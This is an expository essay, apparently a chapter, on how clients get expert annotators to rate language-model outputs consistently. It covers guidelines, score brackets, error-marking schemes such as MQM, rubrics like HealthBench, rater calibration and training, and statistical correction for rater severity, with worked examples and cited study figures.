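Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks a model whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The model answers that she can take 400 mg with food, up to three times a day, for a few days. The answer is in bullet points and warns about stomach irritation. It doesn't mention that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or that combining it with lisinopril can harm the kidneys.

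Three doctors receive this guideline: "Rate the quality of the advice from 1 to 5, using your professional judgment." Dr. Adams gives the answer a 2 because of the missing warning. Dr. Brown ignores the omission because he pictures a healthy patient, for whom a few days of ibuprofen carry little risk. He takes off one point for the bullet points and gives the answer a 4. Dr. Clark also gives it a 2, but for a reason unrelated to Dr. Adams's. She would have recommended rest and water before any painkiller.

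The client then revises the guideline:

1. Judge the answer for an adult without medical training who may act on it without seeing a doctor.
2. Count a risk as missing if the official leaflet for either medicine names it and it applies to what the patient has said.
3. Don't count a treatment as wrong because you would have chosen another accepted one.
4. Ignore layout and tone.
5. For each fault, quote the passage or state what is missing, and name the rule that makes it a fault.
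6. Report any danger that these rules don't cover separately, with a source.

Rule 2 supports Adams's objection, and Brown now has to record the omission too, whichever patient he imagines. Rule 3 excludes Clark's objection and rule 4 excludes Brown's. If they follow the rules, all three doctors report the same fault. They may still disagree about how many points to deduct for it. The client can address this by describing what earns each score.

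Rule 6 exists because people who write guidelines can't foresee everything an expert knows. For example, a doctor might suspect that a headache in someone with high blood pressure needs attention in its own right. Without the rule, the guideline would exclude her knowledge along with her opinions.

### Whose opinion the guideline contains

Rule 2 itself expresses an opinion. Leaflets list many risks, and Brown could argue that an answer covering every applicable one would be worse because patients would stop reading. Under the revised guideline, he still has to record the omission, and a model trained on the ratings may learn to repeat the leaflets' long lists of risks.

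The main objection to prescriptive guidelines is that they replace the annotators' opinions with the author's. In the earlier formula for the error of an average rating, b² + v/k, a guideline reduces the variance between raters, v, but can increase their shared bias, b. Three experts with a shared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.81 had an expected squared error of 0.31. If a guideline reduces the variance to 0.36 but raises the bias to 0.5, the experts would agree more closely, but their expected squared error would rise to 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37.

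*CoBia* has two sets of instructions for judging whether an output is biased. Under the narrower set, an output that links a stereotype to poverty or systemic racism can count as agreeing with the biased claim, and *CoBia* treats agreement as bias. A sociologist might object that explaining a pattern isn't endorsing a prejudice. The broader set leaves more room for her view because it exempts factual statements about a group that have no unfair implications. LLM judges using the two sets gave the same verdict on 79% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.53.

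In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured how the habits of people who write instructions can spread to annotators. They studied 14 datasets of test questions that crowd workers wrote after seeing examples. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples followed a single pattern, and so did 60.5% of the workers' questions. In one task about the duration of events, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although they could have been phrased in many other ways. When the researchers removed the examples from the instructions for two of the datasets, the dominant patterns became much less common, so the examples were at least partly the cause.

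These workers were writing questions, not rating answers. But if every example of bad medical advice in a guideline lacks a warning, annotators may well look for missing warnings and overlook a wrong dose. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, perhaps with a different random selection for each annotator. Adding more examples may not be enough, since the workers amplified the pattern in several datasets with relatively many examples.

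Röttger and colleagues answer the objection well by pointing out that people can examine and dispute a written opinion. Brown can point to rule 2 and argue for changing it, but nobody can dispute an annotator's dislike of bullet points when it is hidden in a score of 4. Experts can also help write the rules, which puts their opinions in a document that other experts can criticize.

The reply works only if outsiders can read the guidelines, and most of the papers that Ruan and colleagues examined hadn't released theirs. Some researchers can't release them. For example, *ASPI* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, paraphrases its annotators' instructions because the exact wording is proprietary to the annotation platform.

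Even when a guideline is published, vague wording can conceal an annotator's opinion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that when an LLM judge applies a term such as "appropriate coverage", its value judgment can look as if it followed directly from the rubric. Similarly, if a guideline tells a doctor to check for "appropriate warnings", she has to decide which warnings are appropriate, but her decision can look like the client's.

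## Scales, score brackets and rubrics

Doctors who all report the same missing warning may still deduct one, two or three points for it. A client can reduce such differences by describing what earns each score, by having annotators mark errors or compare two answers instead of scoring one, or by breaking the judgment into yes-or-no questions.

### Describing what earns each score

A score bracket is a point or range on a scale tied to a written description of what earns it. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) used brackets in *LEXAM* to grade language models' answers to law exam questions from the University of Zurich. Three lawyers compared 50 answers with the professors' model solutions and scored them from 0 to 10. They were to give a 5 to an answer that reproduced about half of the relevant content and a 7 to one that reproduced about 70%. Additional content did not lower the score if it was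 legally sound, while misleading content lowered it in proportion to its seriousness.

Suppose a client has a model solution with ten points for the question about the tenant's deposit. Two lawyers, Davis and Evans, score a model's answer from 0 to 10, at first without score brackets. Davis finds five of the ten points. She considers half a solution a fail, which to her means a 4, and takes off another point for a paragraph on mediation, which the solution doesn't mention, so she gives a 3. Evans finds seven of the points and gives an 8, her usual score for a decent answer.

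With the brackets from *LEXAM*, Davis has to give a 5 and Evans a 7, so the gap shrinks from five points to two. Two of the three lost points came from the lawyers using the numbers differently, and one came from Davis's objection to the paragraph on mediation.

The remaining gap is a disagreement about content. According to the solution, the landlord must list his deductions in writing and return the rest within 30 days. According to the model's answer, he must "explain" his deductions and return the rest "promptly". Evans counts both points as made, but Davis counts neither, because a tenant who doesn't know the deadline can't tell when the landlord has missed it. The brackets don't resolve this, so the client would have to specify how closely an answer must match the solution and whether "half" means half of the points or half of what matters to the tenant.

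Score brackets mostly reduce differences in severity (s_j in the earlier formula) and leave disagreements about content (p_ij) in place. They therefore change little when the same lawyers score every answer and the client only wants to rank the models.

The lawyers in *LEXAM* differed by 1.95 points on average. Their scores correlated at 0.70, but weighted kappa, which also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, was only 0.49. The two lawyers whose scores correlated best (0.75) also had the widest average gap (2.14 points), so they mostly ranked the answers alike but used the scale differently. A gap of about 2 points is large for these answers. In the paper's test, a dummy grader that gave every answer a 4 was closer to the average of two lawyers' scores about as often as the third lawyer was.

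The gap might have been even wider without brackets, but nobody scored the answers that way. The lawyers' instructions also conflicted slightly. The lawyers had seen the prompt for the LLM judges, under which judges should generally deduct points for additional content unless they were certain it was correct and relevant. A lawyer who was unsure about an extra argument could have followed either rule. The LLM judges used a similar scale and also differed in strictness. On average, GPT-4o scored the answers 1.19 points above the lawyers' mean, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored them 0.39 points below it.

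Brackets are harder to write without a model solution, because they then depend on words such as "adequate". The psychiatrists disagreed widely even though every point on their scales had a written description. Absolute wording may also cause disagreement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that automatic judges and human raters interpreted top levels such as "Entirely accurate" differently. On one dataset, an automatic judge seldom chose the top level for accuracy, while the human raters often did. On another, five automatic judges sometimes all chose the top level for coherence when the human label was one level lower. The researchers didn't test whether milder wording would help.

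A definition can also change scores without bringing raters much closer together. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) had eight language models place political actors on numerical scales, with and without written definitions. The definitions reduced the average gap between two models only from 2.43 to 2.12 points. But one model moved Likud, the Israeli party, from +4 to −3 on liberal democracy once the definition covered how a party uses power as well as whether it holds elections. The person who wrote the definition therefore affected that score more than the choice of model usually did.

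### The length of the scale

Clients also have to decide how many points a scale should have. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on three scales. The items included chatbot answers, summaries and possibly toxic statements. The table gives intraclass correlations of the kind that counts differences in strictness as disagreement:

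| Scale | Mean of 12 students | One student (estimate) | Mean of six models | One model (estimate) | Students' mean and models' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.944 | 0.74 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.950 | 0.76 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.947 | 0.75 | 0.840 |

The estimates for single raters follow from the published figures. If the mean of k raters has a reliability of R, one rater has a reliability of

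R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For the students on the shortest scale, this is 0.957 / (12 − 11 × 0.957), or 0.65.

The students agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. Most of the drop came from the six men, whose agreement fell from 0.904 to 0.836, while the six women's barely changed (0.933 and 0.932). A couple of students using the 0–10 scale oddly could have caused the drop. All raters could give fractional scores, so a 4.5 on the 0–5 scale was the same grade as a 9 on the 0–10 scale. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers, not how many grades raters can usefully distinguish.

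The models agreed with one another about equally well on all three scales. Their agreement was slightly higher on the 0 to 10 scale, where they agreed least with the students. A developer who chose the scale on which LLM judges agreed most would therefore have picked the worst of the three for matching the students. Each model's own scores also depended on the scale, especially for open-ended tasks. Agreement between a model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.958 for moral questions but only 0.740 for chatbot answers.

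Li and colleagues had no domain experts, and the differences among their human raters are small. An expert's dislike of bullet points would probably affect their scores on any of these scales, so the length of the scale seems minor compared with what each score means.

### Marking errors

Annotators can also list an answer's errors and leave the score to a formula. The professionals who marked and classified translation errors for Freitag and colleagues used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the scheme with more than 100 error types. A major error, such as a seriously changed meaning, costs 5 points, and a minor one, such as clumsy grammar, costs 1:

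score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors) − 0 × (neutral remarks)

Neutral remarks let a translator record changes he would make out of personal preference without lowering the translation's score. Suppose he finds one mistranslation and two grammar mistakes, and would also have written "large" instead of "big". If he records the word choice as neutral, the translation gets −5 − 2 − 0 = −7.

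If he instead believes that "big" is wrong in formal prose, he will mark a minor error and the score will be −8. The weights limit the effect of a single quibble, but five quibbles lower the score as much as one mistranslation, and two translators who disagree over whether an error is major or minor differ by 4 points.

MQM is slow, and raters have to learn the error types first. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler method in which raters mark each error as major or minor without naming its type, then score the passage from 0 to 100. The scale has descriptions at 0, 33, 66 and 100. At 66, for example, a translation keeps most of the meaning but may have some grammar mistakes. Raters can see the errors they marked when they choose the score.

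The researchers tested both methods on German translations of English texts, produced by 12 systems and one human. Ten professionals used MQM, the older method, in which they were experienced. Eight bilingual speakers and, separately, ten translators used the new one. Each method ranked 74 of the 78 possible pairs of these 13 sources in the same order as an earlier, more thorough MQM evaluation. The typical rater needed 34 seconds per passage with the new method and 49 with MQM, which the researchers report as a 32% saving. They also paid the MQM professionals twice as much per hour as the other raters. The new method removes the need for MQM training, but it doesn't make lay annotators sufficient, since every rater still had to know both languages well.

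The new method also seemed to produce better agreement. The scores of its two groups correlated at 0.482, compared with 0.281 between the new MQM ratings and the earlier MQM evaluation. That comparison is uneven, because the earlier raters used different software and marked 3.37 errors per passage, while the new ones marked 0.53. When raters repeated their work two months later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.403 under the new method and 0.189 under MQM. On a rank-based measure of how well raters agreed with themselves, however, MQM scored 0.207 and the new method 0.149, although Kocmi and colleagues write that their method did better on every such measure.

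A better argument for the final score is that it was less affected by how readily people mark errors. The translators marked 1.00 errors per passage and the bilingual speakers 0.45, so under the MQM formula the translators' marks would have made the same translations look twice as bad. But the average scores on the 0 to 100 scale were close, at 84.5 from the translators and 81.8 from the bilingual speakers.

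The final score also gives raters' opinions a new way to affect the result. The method's tutorial teaches raters to give about 70 out of 100 to a translation that has no marked errors but doesn't read very naturally. In MQM, a translator could record a dislike of the phrasing in the neutral category without lowering the score, whereas here it can lower the score by 30 points. Raters also caught fewer errors with the new method. When the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, raters marked these passages 56% of the time, compared with 76% for the MQM professionals. They did usually give the garbled version a lower score, so the method is better suited to ranking systems than to listing their mistakes.

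### Comparing two answers

A translator who sees one translation at a time may mark an error in it and overlook the same error in the next. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing two translations together helps. Professional translators used MQM on one translation at a time, used it on two side by side, and simply chose the better of two, with ties allowed. The same three people rated each translation in all three ways.

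When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, the translators marked it consistently 26.78% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 67.50% if they saw them together. From English to German, the figure rose from 45.07% to 78.7%. If a translator dislikes a phrase that occurs in both versions but marks it in only one, his taste may decide which version wins, whereas marking it in both would lower both scores equally. Side-by-side rating makes this inconsistency rarer, but his taste can still affect the result when the phrase occurs in only one version.

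Agreement between translators improved less. With side-by-side MQM, alpha rose from 0.218 to 0.251 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.359 for English to German. When the translators only chose the better version, alpha was 0.238 and 0.240, respectively. Song and colleagues concede the increase for these experts wasn't significant and suggest crowd workers might gain more. They also collected the separate ratings a year before the others, so the translators' habits could have changed in between.

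Ties were more common when translators compared the two versions directly. For Chinese-to-English translation, 7.36% of comparisons were ties when translators rated the versions separately, 16.55% with side-by-side MQM and 18.55% when they only chose the better one. Some of the preferences in the separate ratings therefore probably reflected only what the translator happened to notice. Choosing the better version costs about a third less than MQM and mostly produced the same ranking of systems, but translators give no reasons, so a client can't tell whether they preferred a version for its accuracy or its style.

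### Rubrics

With a rubric, experts decide in advance what a good answer must contain, and someone else can check whether it does. A lay annotator may not know that a landlord has to return the deposit within 30 days, but he can check whether an answer mentions it. Rubrics can therefore separate an expert's knowledge from her reaction to a particular answer.

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later benchmark for Chinese medical language models, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

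score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

To check the judging, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met 34 general criteria, not the thousands written for single conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas found in these data that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though they only had to answer yes or no. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, and physicians judged a criterion met 77.0% of the time. Two people who answered yes at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The physicians agreed on 77.5%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

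Vague wording seems to explain only a little of the disagreement among physicians. They disagreed somewhat more about criteria that called for an evaluation than about factual ones, but wording accounted for about 1% of the variation in disagreement. They mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. That pattern is partly circular, because an answer counts as borderline when physicians split on it.

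Experts agreed more in a later benchmark for law and finance. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each. Every criterion had to have a true-or-false answer, cover a single point and contain all the information needed to judge it. For each criterion, the experts chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked it against the rules.

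At the end, an independent expert accepted or rejected each criterion, and the experts agreed on 93.9%. They agreed less on whether answers met the criteria. For 101 tasks, two experts judged answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their kappa was 0.589. GPT-4.1, as the judge, had an average kappa of 0.605 with the same experts, so a language model could apply these criteria about as well as a second professional. Kappa may have been higher than in HealthBench because the criteria were more specific, but the subjects and answers also differed.

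The 93.9% figure is also easier to reach than it may seem, because the independent expert only had to find a finished criterion valid. A lawyer could accept all 17 criteria in a typical legal rubric and still think it omits the most important one.

### Opinion in the criteria and their weights

Like guidelines, rubrics can move experts' opinions to an earlier stage instead of removing them. *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another.

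Take the two doctors who disagreed about the ibuprofen answer. Dr. Adams wants a warning about the kidneys, and Dr. Brown worries that patients stop reading long answers. They agree on three criteria. Adams gives 8 points for the warning, 4 for the correct dose and 2 for brevity. Brown gives 3, 4 and 6. They then judge two answers and tick exactly the same boxes:

| Answer | Criteria met | Score with Adams's weights | Score with Brown's weights |
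|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Warning, dose | 12/14 = 86% | 7/13 = 54% |
| Short | Dose, brevity | 6/14 = 43% | 10/13 = 77% |

Kappa between the two doctors would be perfect, yet each would rank the answers in the opposite order.

Rubric designers choose how much each criterion counts. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, an answer loses 5 points for failing one safety criterion and 1 point for failing a formatting criterion. Most doctors would probably agree that safety matters more, but not necessarily that it matters five times as much. Designers also choose how to combine the points. In HealthBench, an answer can make up for a missing warning by meeting enough other criteria, while *ClinConsensus* requires answers to reach a minimum level of coverage.

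The evidence suggests that the choice of criteria matters more than their weights. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) used rubrics to judge which of two sets of search results was better. With the full rubric, a model agreed with people's verdicts on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs. Giving every criterion the same weight lowered agreement by only 0.3 percentage points, while removing all the negative criteria lowered it by 6.5 points. Weights matter little when a result that meets one criterion tends to meet the others, but they matter more when criteria conflict, as they do for Adams and Brown.

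In *RubricBench* (2026), people judged pairs of answers using rubrics written either by people or by a Gemini model. They chose the correct answer 92.0% of the time with the human rubrics and 61.0% with Gemini's, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that gap could exist because the people who labeled the correct answers shared the standards of those who wrote the human rubrics. But the result still shows that annotators who follow a poor rubric will produce poor ratings, regardless of their own knowledge.

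Rubrics can differ even when the same writer produces them. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three separate rubrics for each programming task. The three gave almost the same total weight to each broad category, but the score of a given piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with one rubric (standard deviations of 0.0814 and 0.0200). Physicians from different schools of thought might write rubrics that differ more, although they might also be more consistent than a language model about what is essential.

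A criterion can also require a particular position on a disputed question. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes an ethics question about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric lists a clear statement that nobody should override the refusal as essential. One answer concluded that overriding it could be justified, and LLM judges gave that answer very different ratings. The researchers attribute this to differences in how strictly the judges apply explicit criteria. A human ethicist who rated the answer highly might instead do so because they disagree with the criterion.

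Some researchers now try to control how rubrics are written as well as how they are used. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians weighted the criteria by clinical importance and the potential harm of an error. They matched the wording of each criterion to the strength of the evidence, so that "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" mean different things. Three other physicians audited the evidence, and two independent reviewers settled disputes. All of them declared any conflicts of interest, including ties to organizations that write medical guidelines, and a physician with a direct conflict on a criterion took no part in the final decision about it. *GAPS* goes further and generates its criteria automatically from published guidelines. This makes the source of each criterion visible, but the criteria can still reflect the opinions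 of the committees that wrote the guidelines.

These precautions make a rubric easier to defend, but they don't measure how much opinion is left in it. A more direct test would have two groups of physicians independently write rubrics for the same questions and score the same models with both. If the models ranked in the same order, a client could rely on either rubric to choose a model, even if the scores differed.

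## Training experts and combining their ratings

Two lawyers can interpret the same rubric differently, as Davis and Evans did when a model's answer told the landlord to return the deposit "promptly". Clients try to settle such differences through calibration before the rating starts. Some differences remain, and the client then has to correct for them or decide how to combine the conflicting ratings.

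### Calibration step by step

Suppose Davis and Evans are going to grade 500 answers about deposits. The client first picks 20 practice answers. Chen and colleagues, who built the Thomson Reuters model, recommend a varied batch with many borderline cases, because easy answers won't show where annotators differ. The lawyers score the batch separately before discussing it, so neither can adopt the other's opinion.

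They then compare scores. Evans thinks "promptly" states the deadline and Davis thinks it doesn't. If they can't agree, a neutral expert whom the client appointed in advance decides, so that the point doesn't go to whoever argues longer. Suppose the expert agrees with Davis. The client adds a rule that an answer states the deadline only if it gives the number of days, and the lawyers score a second batch. That batch should contain new answers, because the lawyers could score the old ones by remembering what they had agreed.

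For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, researchers repeated the practice round until agreement was stable. They then tested whether the guideline worked for people who had not helped develop it. The two original annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.75 for logic and 0.71 for realism. Two newcomers labeled 30 episodes, with agreement of 0.90 and 0.78. Thirty episodes is a small sample, but the newcomers would probably have done worse if the original pair had relied on unwritten understandings.

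Calibration can also go too far if annotators learn to guess each other's scores instead of judging the answer. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, warns against forcing agreement on ambiguous cases. Its annotators used calibration to agree on when to call a case undecidable. The researchers also left the practice examples, which the annotators had already discussed, out of their agreement figures.

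Chen and colleagues advise measuring agreement once the main annotation begins, sending only disputed answers back for discussion, and using the reconciled labels as reference labels. They call skipping calibration the most common cause of low agreement, but this is a judgment from experience, since they don't compare projects with and without calibration.

### Watching for drift

Annotators' standards can shift during a long job because they get tired or because a mediocre answer looks good after many bad ones. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) took unusually thorough precautions against this. Three researchers with experience in clinical informatics scored the documentation of 56 medical benchmarks, rather than model outputs, on 46 criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. They received the criteria a week ahead and met to clear up ambiguities. After each had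 scored at least three benchmarks, they met again and revised their earlier scores. On five benchmarks that all three scored, kappa was 0.78. During the main work, a weekly panel settled uncertain cases, and the team checked each person's distribution of scores every day for signs of consistently high or low scoring.

The daily check is less informative than it sounds, because each researcher scored only one or two benchmarks a day and a high average could just mean a good benchmark. The team also had a rule to give the lower score in borderline cases. This probably improved agreement, but it did so by making everyone stricter in the same way. During the main work, the researchers also saw a language model's suggested scores, which could have made their own scores more similar.

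A client can check for drift more directly by hiding answers with known labels among the others. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 annotators labeled comments about the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh after all of them had reached the required kappa of 0.65 on a qualifying test. After that, 2% of the comments were hidden checks. Annotators who fell below the threshold had to stop, retrain and qualify again, and other people reviewed the labels they had recently given. At that rate, someone who labels 500 comments gets about ten checks, so one mistake lowers their agreement by ten percentage points. Ten checks can catch an annotator who has stopped reading, but probably not one who has become slightly stricter.

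Researchers who use language models as annotators can apply a stricter rule. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of examples whenever the model changes, and pausing if kappa has moved by 0.05 or more. Human annotators would remember a fixed set, so they need new examples each time. Chance alone can then move kappa by 0.05 or more unless the sets are large.

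None of these checks shows whether a change is for the worse. If a doctor grows stricter because she has learned to spot an error that models keep making, the client should have her rescore the early answers rather than retrain her.

### Experiments on rater training

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on rater training, mostly with people who judge job performance. The best-supported method is frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard through examples and their correct scores. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) pooled four studies that randomly assigned 471 American students to 45 minutes of this training or to a control session.

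The trained students heard definitions of five qualities, such as decisiveness, along with the descriptions on the rating scale and examples of behavior at different levels. They rated a practice video and compared their ratings on a whiteboard. The trainer then gave and explained the target score for each quality. The control group heard the same definitions but otherwise only watched a general film about assessment. Everyone then rated videos of two executives, one weak and one strong. The training helped most with recognizing weak performance, but that may be due to the particular videos, since there was only one of each kind.

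*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many such experiments and found that the training makes ratings more accurate. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports an effect of 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 in an older and much smaller meta-analysis. If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters on the newer estimate and 80% on the older one.

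Some of this may come from practice rather than from the shared standard. *Rater training*, a later experiment, criticizes earlier studies for using weak control groups that made it easy for training to look effective. Repeatedly giving practice ratings improved accuracy compared with a more rigorous control group.

Training can also reduce severity without making ratings more accurate. One older method teaches raters about common errors, such as scoring too leniently or letting one impression affect every score. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that it reduces these errors but can make ratings less accurate. A plausible reason is that raters who are told they are too lenient will lower all their scores, including the ones that were right.

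In their own experiment, 85 students received one of three kinds of training, all three, or none. Those who received all three came closest to the experts' scores for how well an employee did his assigned tasks. Their scores for his helpfulness to colleagues didn't improve, but working adults' scores did in a second study. The groups had only 15 to 19 students each, and students signed up for sessions by availability, so the groups may have differed from the start.

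These results are difficult to apply to domain experts because "accuracy" here usually means closeness to scores that experts have agreed on. In the experiments that Gorman and colleagues pooled, three graduate students trained in assessment set the target scores by consensus, so the training moved novices towards the judgments of people who knew more. When the trainees are psychiatrists, the target scores come from another psychiatrist, and training might only replace the trainees' opinions with the trainer's.

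Experts may also be harder to train. According to *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for medical educators, doctors who assess trainees use criteria from their own education and practice. The guidelines say that training reduces these idiosyncrasies but doesn't eliminate them, and that they can be useful if they rest on good evidence. Written standards alone seem to help even less than training. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a list of benchmarks wasn't enough for at least some specialist handlers of search dogs, and the researchers suggest adding examples and discussion. The three psychiatrists had both in their 90-minute session and still disagreed widely.

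When the right answer is known, researchers can test whether training improves accuracy or only agreement. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tested three kinds of short training on lay people who guessed whether a person or a machine had written a text. Only the training based on examples significantly improved their accuracy. Agreement stayed very low (an alpha of 0.11 or less), and groups that agreed more weren't more accurate.

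### Calibrated experts and a blind judge

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-calibrated experts agree because they are right. Three people with a background in education labeled 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI system, choosing from 72 codes such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". Before starting, they went through three rounds of calibration and wrote down how to handle borderline cases. Five language models labeled the same messages, using definitions the human coders had written.

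The researchers measured agreement as the number of codes two coders shared, divided by the number of codes either had used. If one chose "Grading" and the other chose "Grading" and "Unit Planning", they scored 1/2. The human coders averaged 0.52 with one another, while the models averaged 0.30 with the human coders. Most researchers would conclude that the models did worse.

Another education researcher, who had taught in schools and had no part in the coding, then compared 555 pairs of human and model codes without knowing which was which. This judge had a preference in 515 cases and chose the human codes in 265 of them (51.5%), close to chance. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders 58.8% of the time, but GPT-4o only 39.8%.

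For some codes, the human coders agreed fairly well with one another but the judge sided against them. For "Entire Lesson Planning", agreement among the human coders was 0.50. When only the model had applied this code, the judge preferred its version 56% of the time. When only the human had applied it, the judge preferred the human's version 32% of the time. Liu and colleagues infer that the coders shared too narrow a reading. A narrow reading would explain the 56% but not the 32%, because coders who apply a code sparingly should be right more often when they do apply it. The coders may instead have had a different idea of the code, or the judge may have based its choices on other codes in the two versions.

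On other codes, the judge strongly favored the humans. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which involves adapting help to students' levels, the corresponding figures were 86% for the humans' applications and 27% for the models'. Models seem to struggle when a teacher's purpose is only implied.

These percentages are rough, because the typical code had only 18 disputed cases and a different judge might have sided with the coders more often. The study also had no uncalibrated coders, so it can't show whether calibration created the shared readings. But it shows why a client shouldn't take agreement after calibration as proof of quality.

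### Revising another expert's marks

Instead of discussing their ratings, experts can revise one another's. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of news, then gave the marked translations to a translator for revision. The marks came from the same translator, another translator or an automatic system, and the reviser didn't know which. The table shows what revisers did, as a percentage of the existing marks, with Chinese to English before the slash and English to German after it:

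| Origin of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 10.9 / 10.2 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 81.3 / 83.4 | 30.1 / 41.0 |
| Another translator | 25.3 / 20.9 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 61.9 / 67.3 | 59.2 / 54.6 |
| Automatic system | 28.7 / 24.9 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 48.0 / 47.5 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

Revisers added far more marks than they deleted, even when revising their own work, so the main benefit of revision seems to be finding errors that the first pass missed.

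The table also helps separate chance from personal standards. Translators deleted about 10% of their own marks, which suggests how often they change their minds. They deleted 21–25% of other translators' marks. The extra 11–14 percentage points probably reflect real differences in standards, though some translators may have recognized their own marks and been reluctant to delete them.

A reviser might also leave a mark in place only because it is already there. To test this, the researchers planted false marks on random words in one document per language pair and labeled them as major errors. Revisers left 12.8% of these unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. A few revisers account for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%. Most revisers therefore read the marks critically, but a mark on a random word is easy to reject, and they might have accepted a plausible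 complaint about style more often.

Revision also increased agreement between separate groups of translators. From English to German, two translators working alone agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equal, 57.2% of the time. When one had revised his own marks and the other had revised a third translator's, they agreed 65.9% of the time. For Chinese to English, agreement rose from 52.6% to 56.6%. The translators in each comparison had never seen each other's marks, so anchoring on those marks can't explain the increase. But each revised set took two rounds of work, and Riley and colleagues don't compare revision with combining two independent sets of marks, which might have helped as much.

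Starting from automatic marks takes less work, because a person then does only one round. Revising automatic marks took 2–12% less time than starting from nothing and mostly brought the marks closer to those that people had revised. The automatic systems were based on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are long out of date. Newer systems would probably miss fewer errors, but revisers might also accept more of their false marks.

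### Correcting for severity

Analysts can remove differences in severity after the fact by subtracting each rater's average from all of his scores. This is called centering. Suppose the three doctors from the ibuprofen example score four answers from 0 to 10. Each cell shows the original score, then the centered one:

| Answer | Adams | Clark | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 → +4 | 4 → +2 | 2 → −4 |
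| 2 | 7 → +2 | 3 → +1 | 4 → −2 |
| 3 | 3 → −2 | 1 → −1 | 8 → +2 |
| 4 | 1 → −4 | 0 → −2 | 10 → +4 |
| Average | 5 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 6 → 0 |

Clark's average is three points below Adams's, and centering removes that gap. Clark also uses a narrower range than Adams, so her scores count for less in the combined ranking. Analysts can correct this by dividing each centered score by the standard deviation of that rater's scores, which gives z-scores. Adams and Clark then have identical scores: 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26.

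Brown's z-scores are the other two doctors' in reverse order, because he likes short answers and they like thorough ones. Adjusting averages or ranges can't remove that disagreement. In the earlier formula, centering removes s_j, the rater's severity, but leaves p_ij, the rater's particular standards. The combined ranking puts answer 1 first because two of the three doctors rated it highest.

Centering can also hide real differences between models. If Adams reads only one model's answers and Clark reads only another's, both models average 0 after centering, because it removes any difference in the models' quality along with the difference in the doctors' severity. The method works when all raters read the same answers, or large random samples of them.

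A many-facet Rasch model can handle more complicated assignments. Language testers use such models when different examiners grade different candidates. In a simple version, the odds that rater j gives answer i a score of k rather than k − 1 depend on the answer's quality, the rater's strictness and the difficulty of reaching that score:

ln(P_ijk / P_ij(k−1)) = q_i − c_j − d_k

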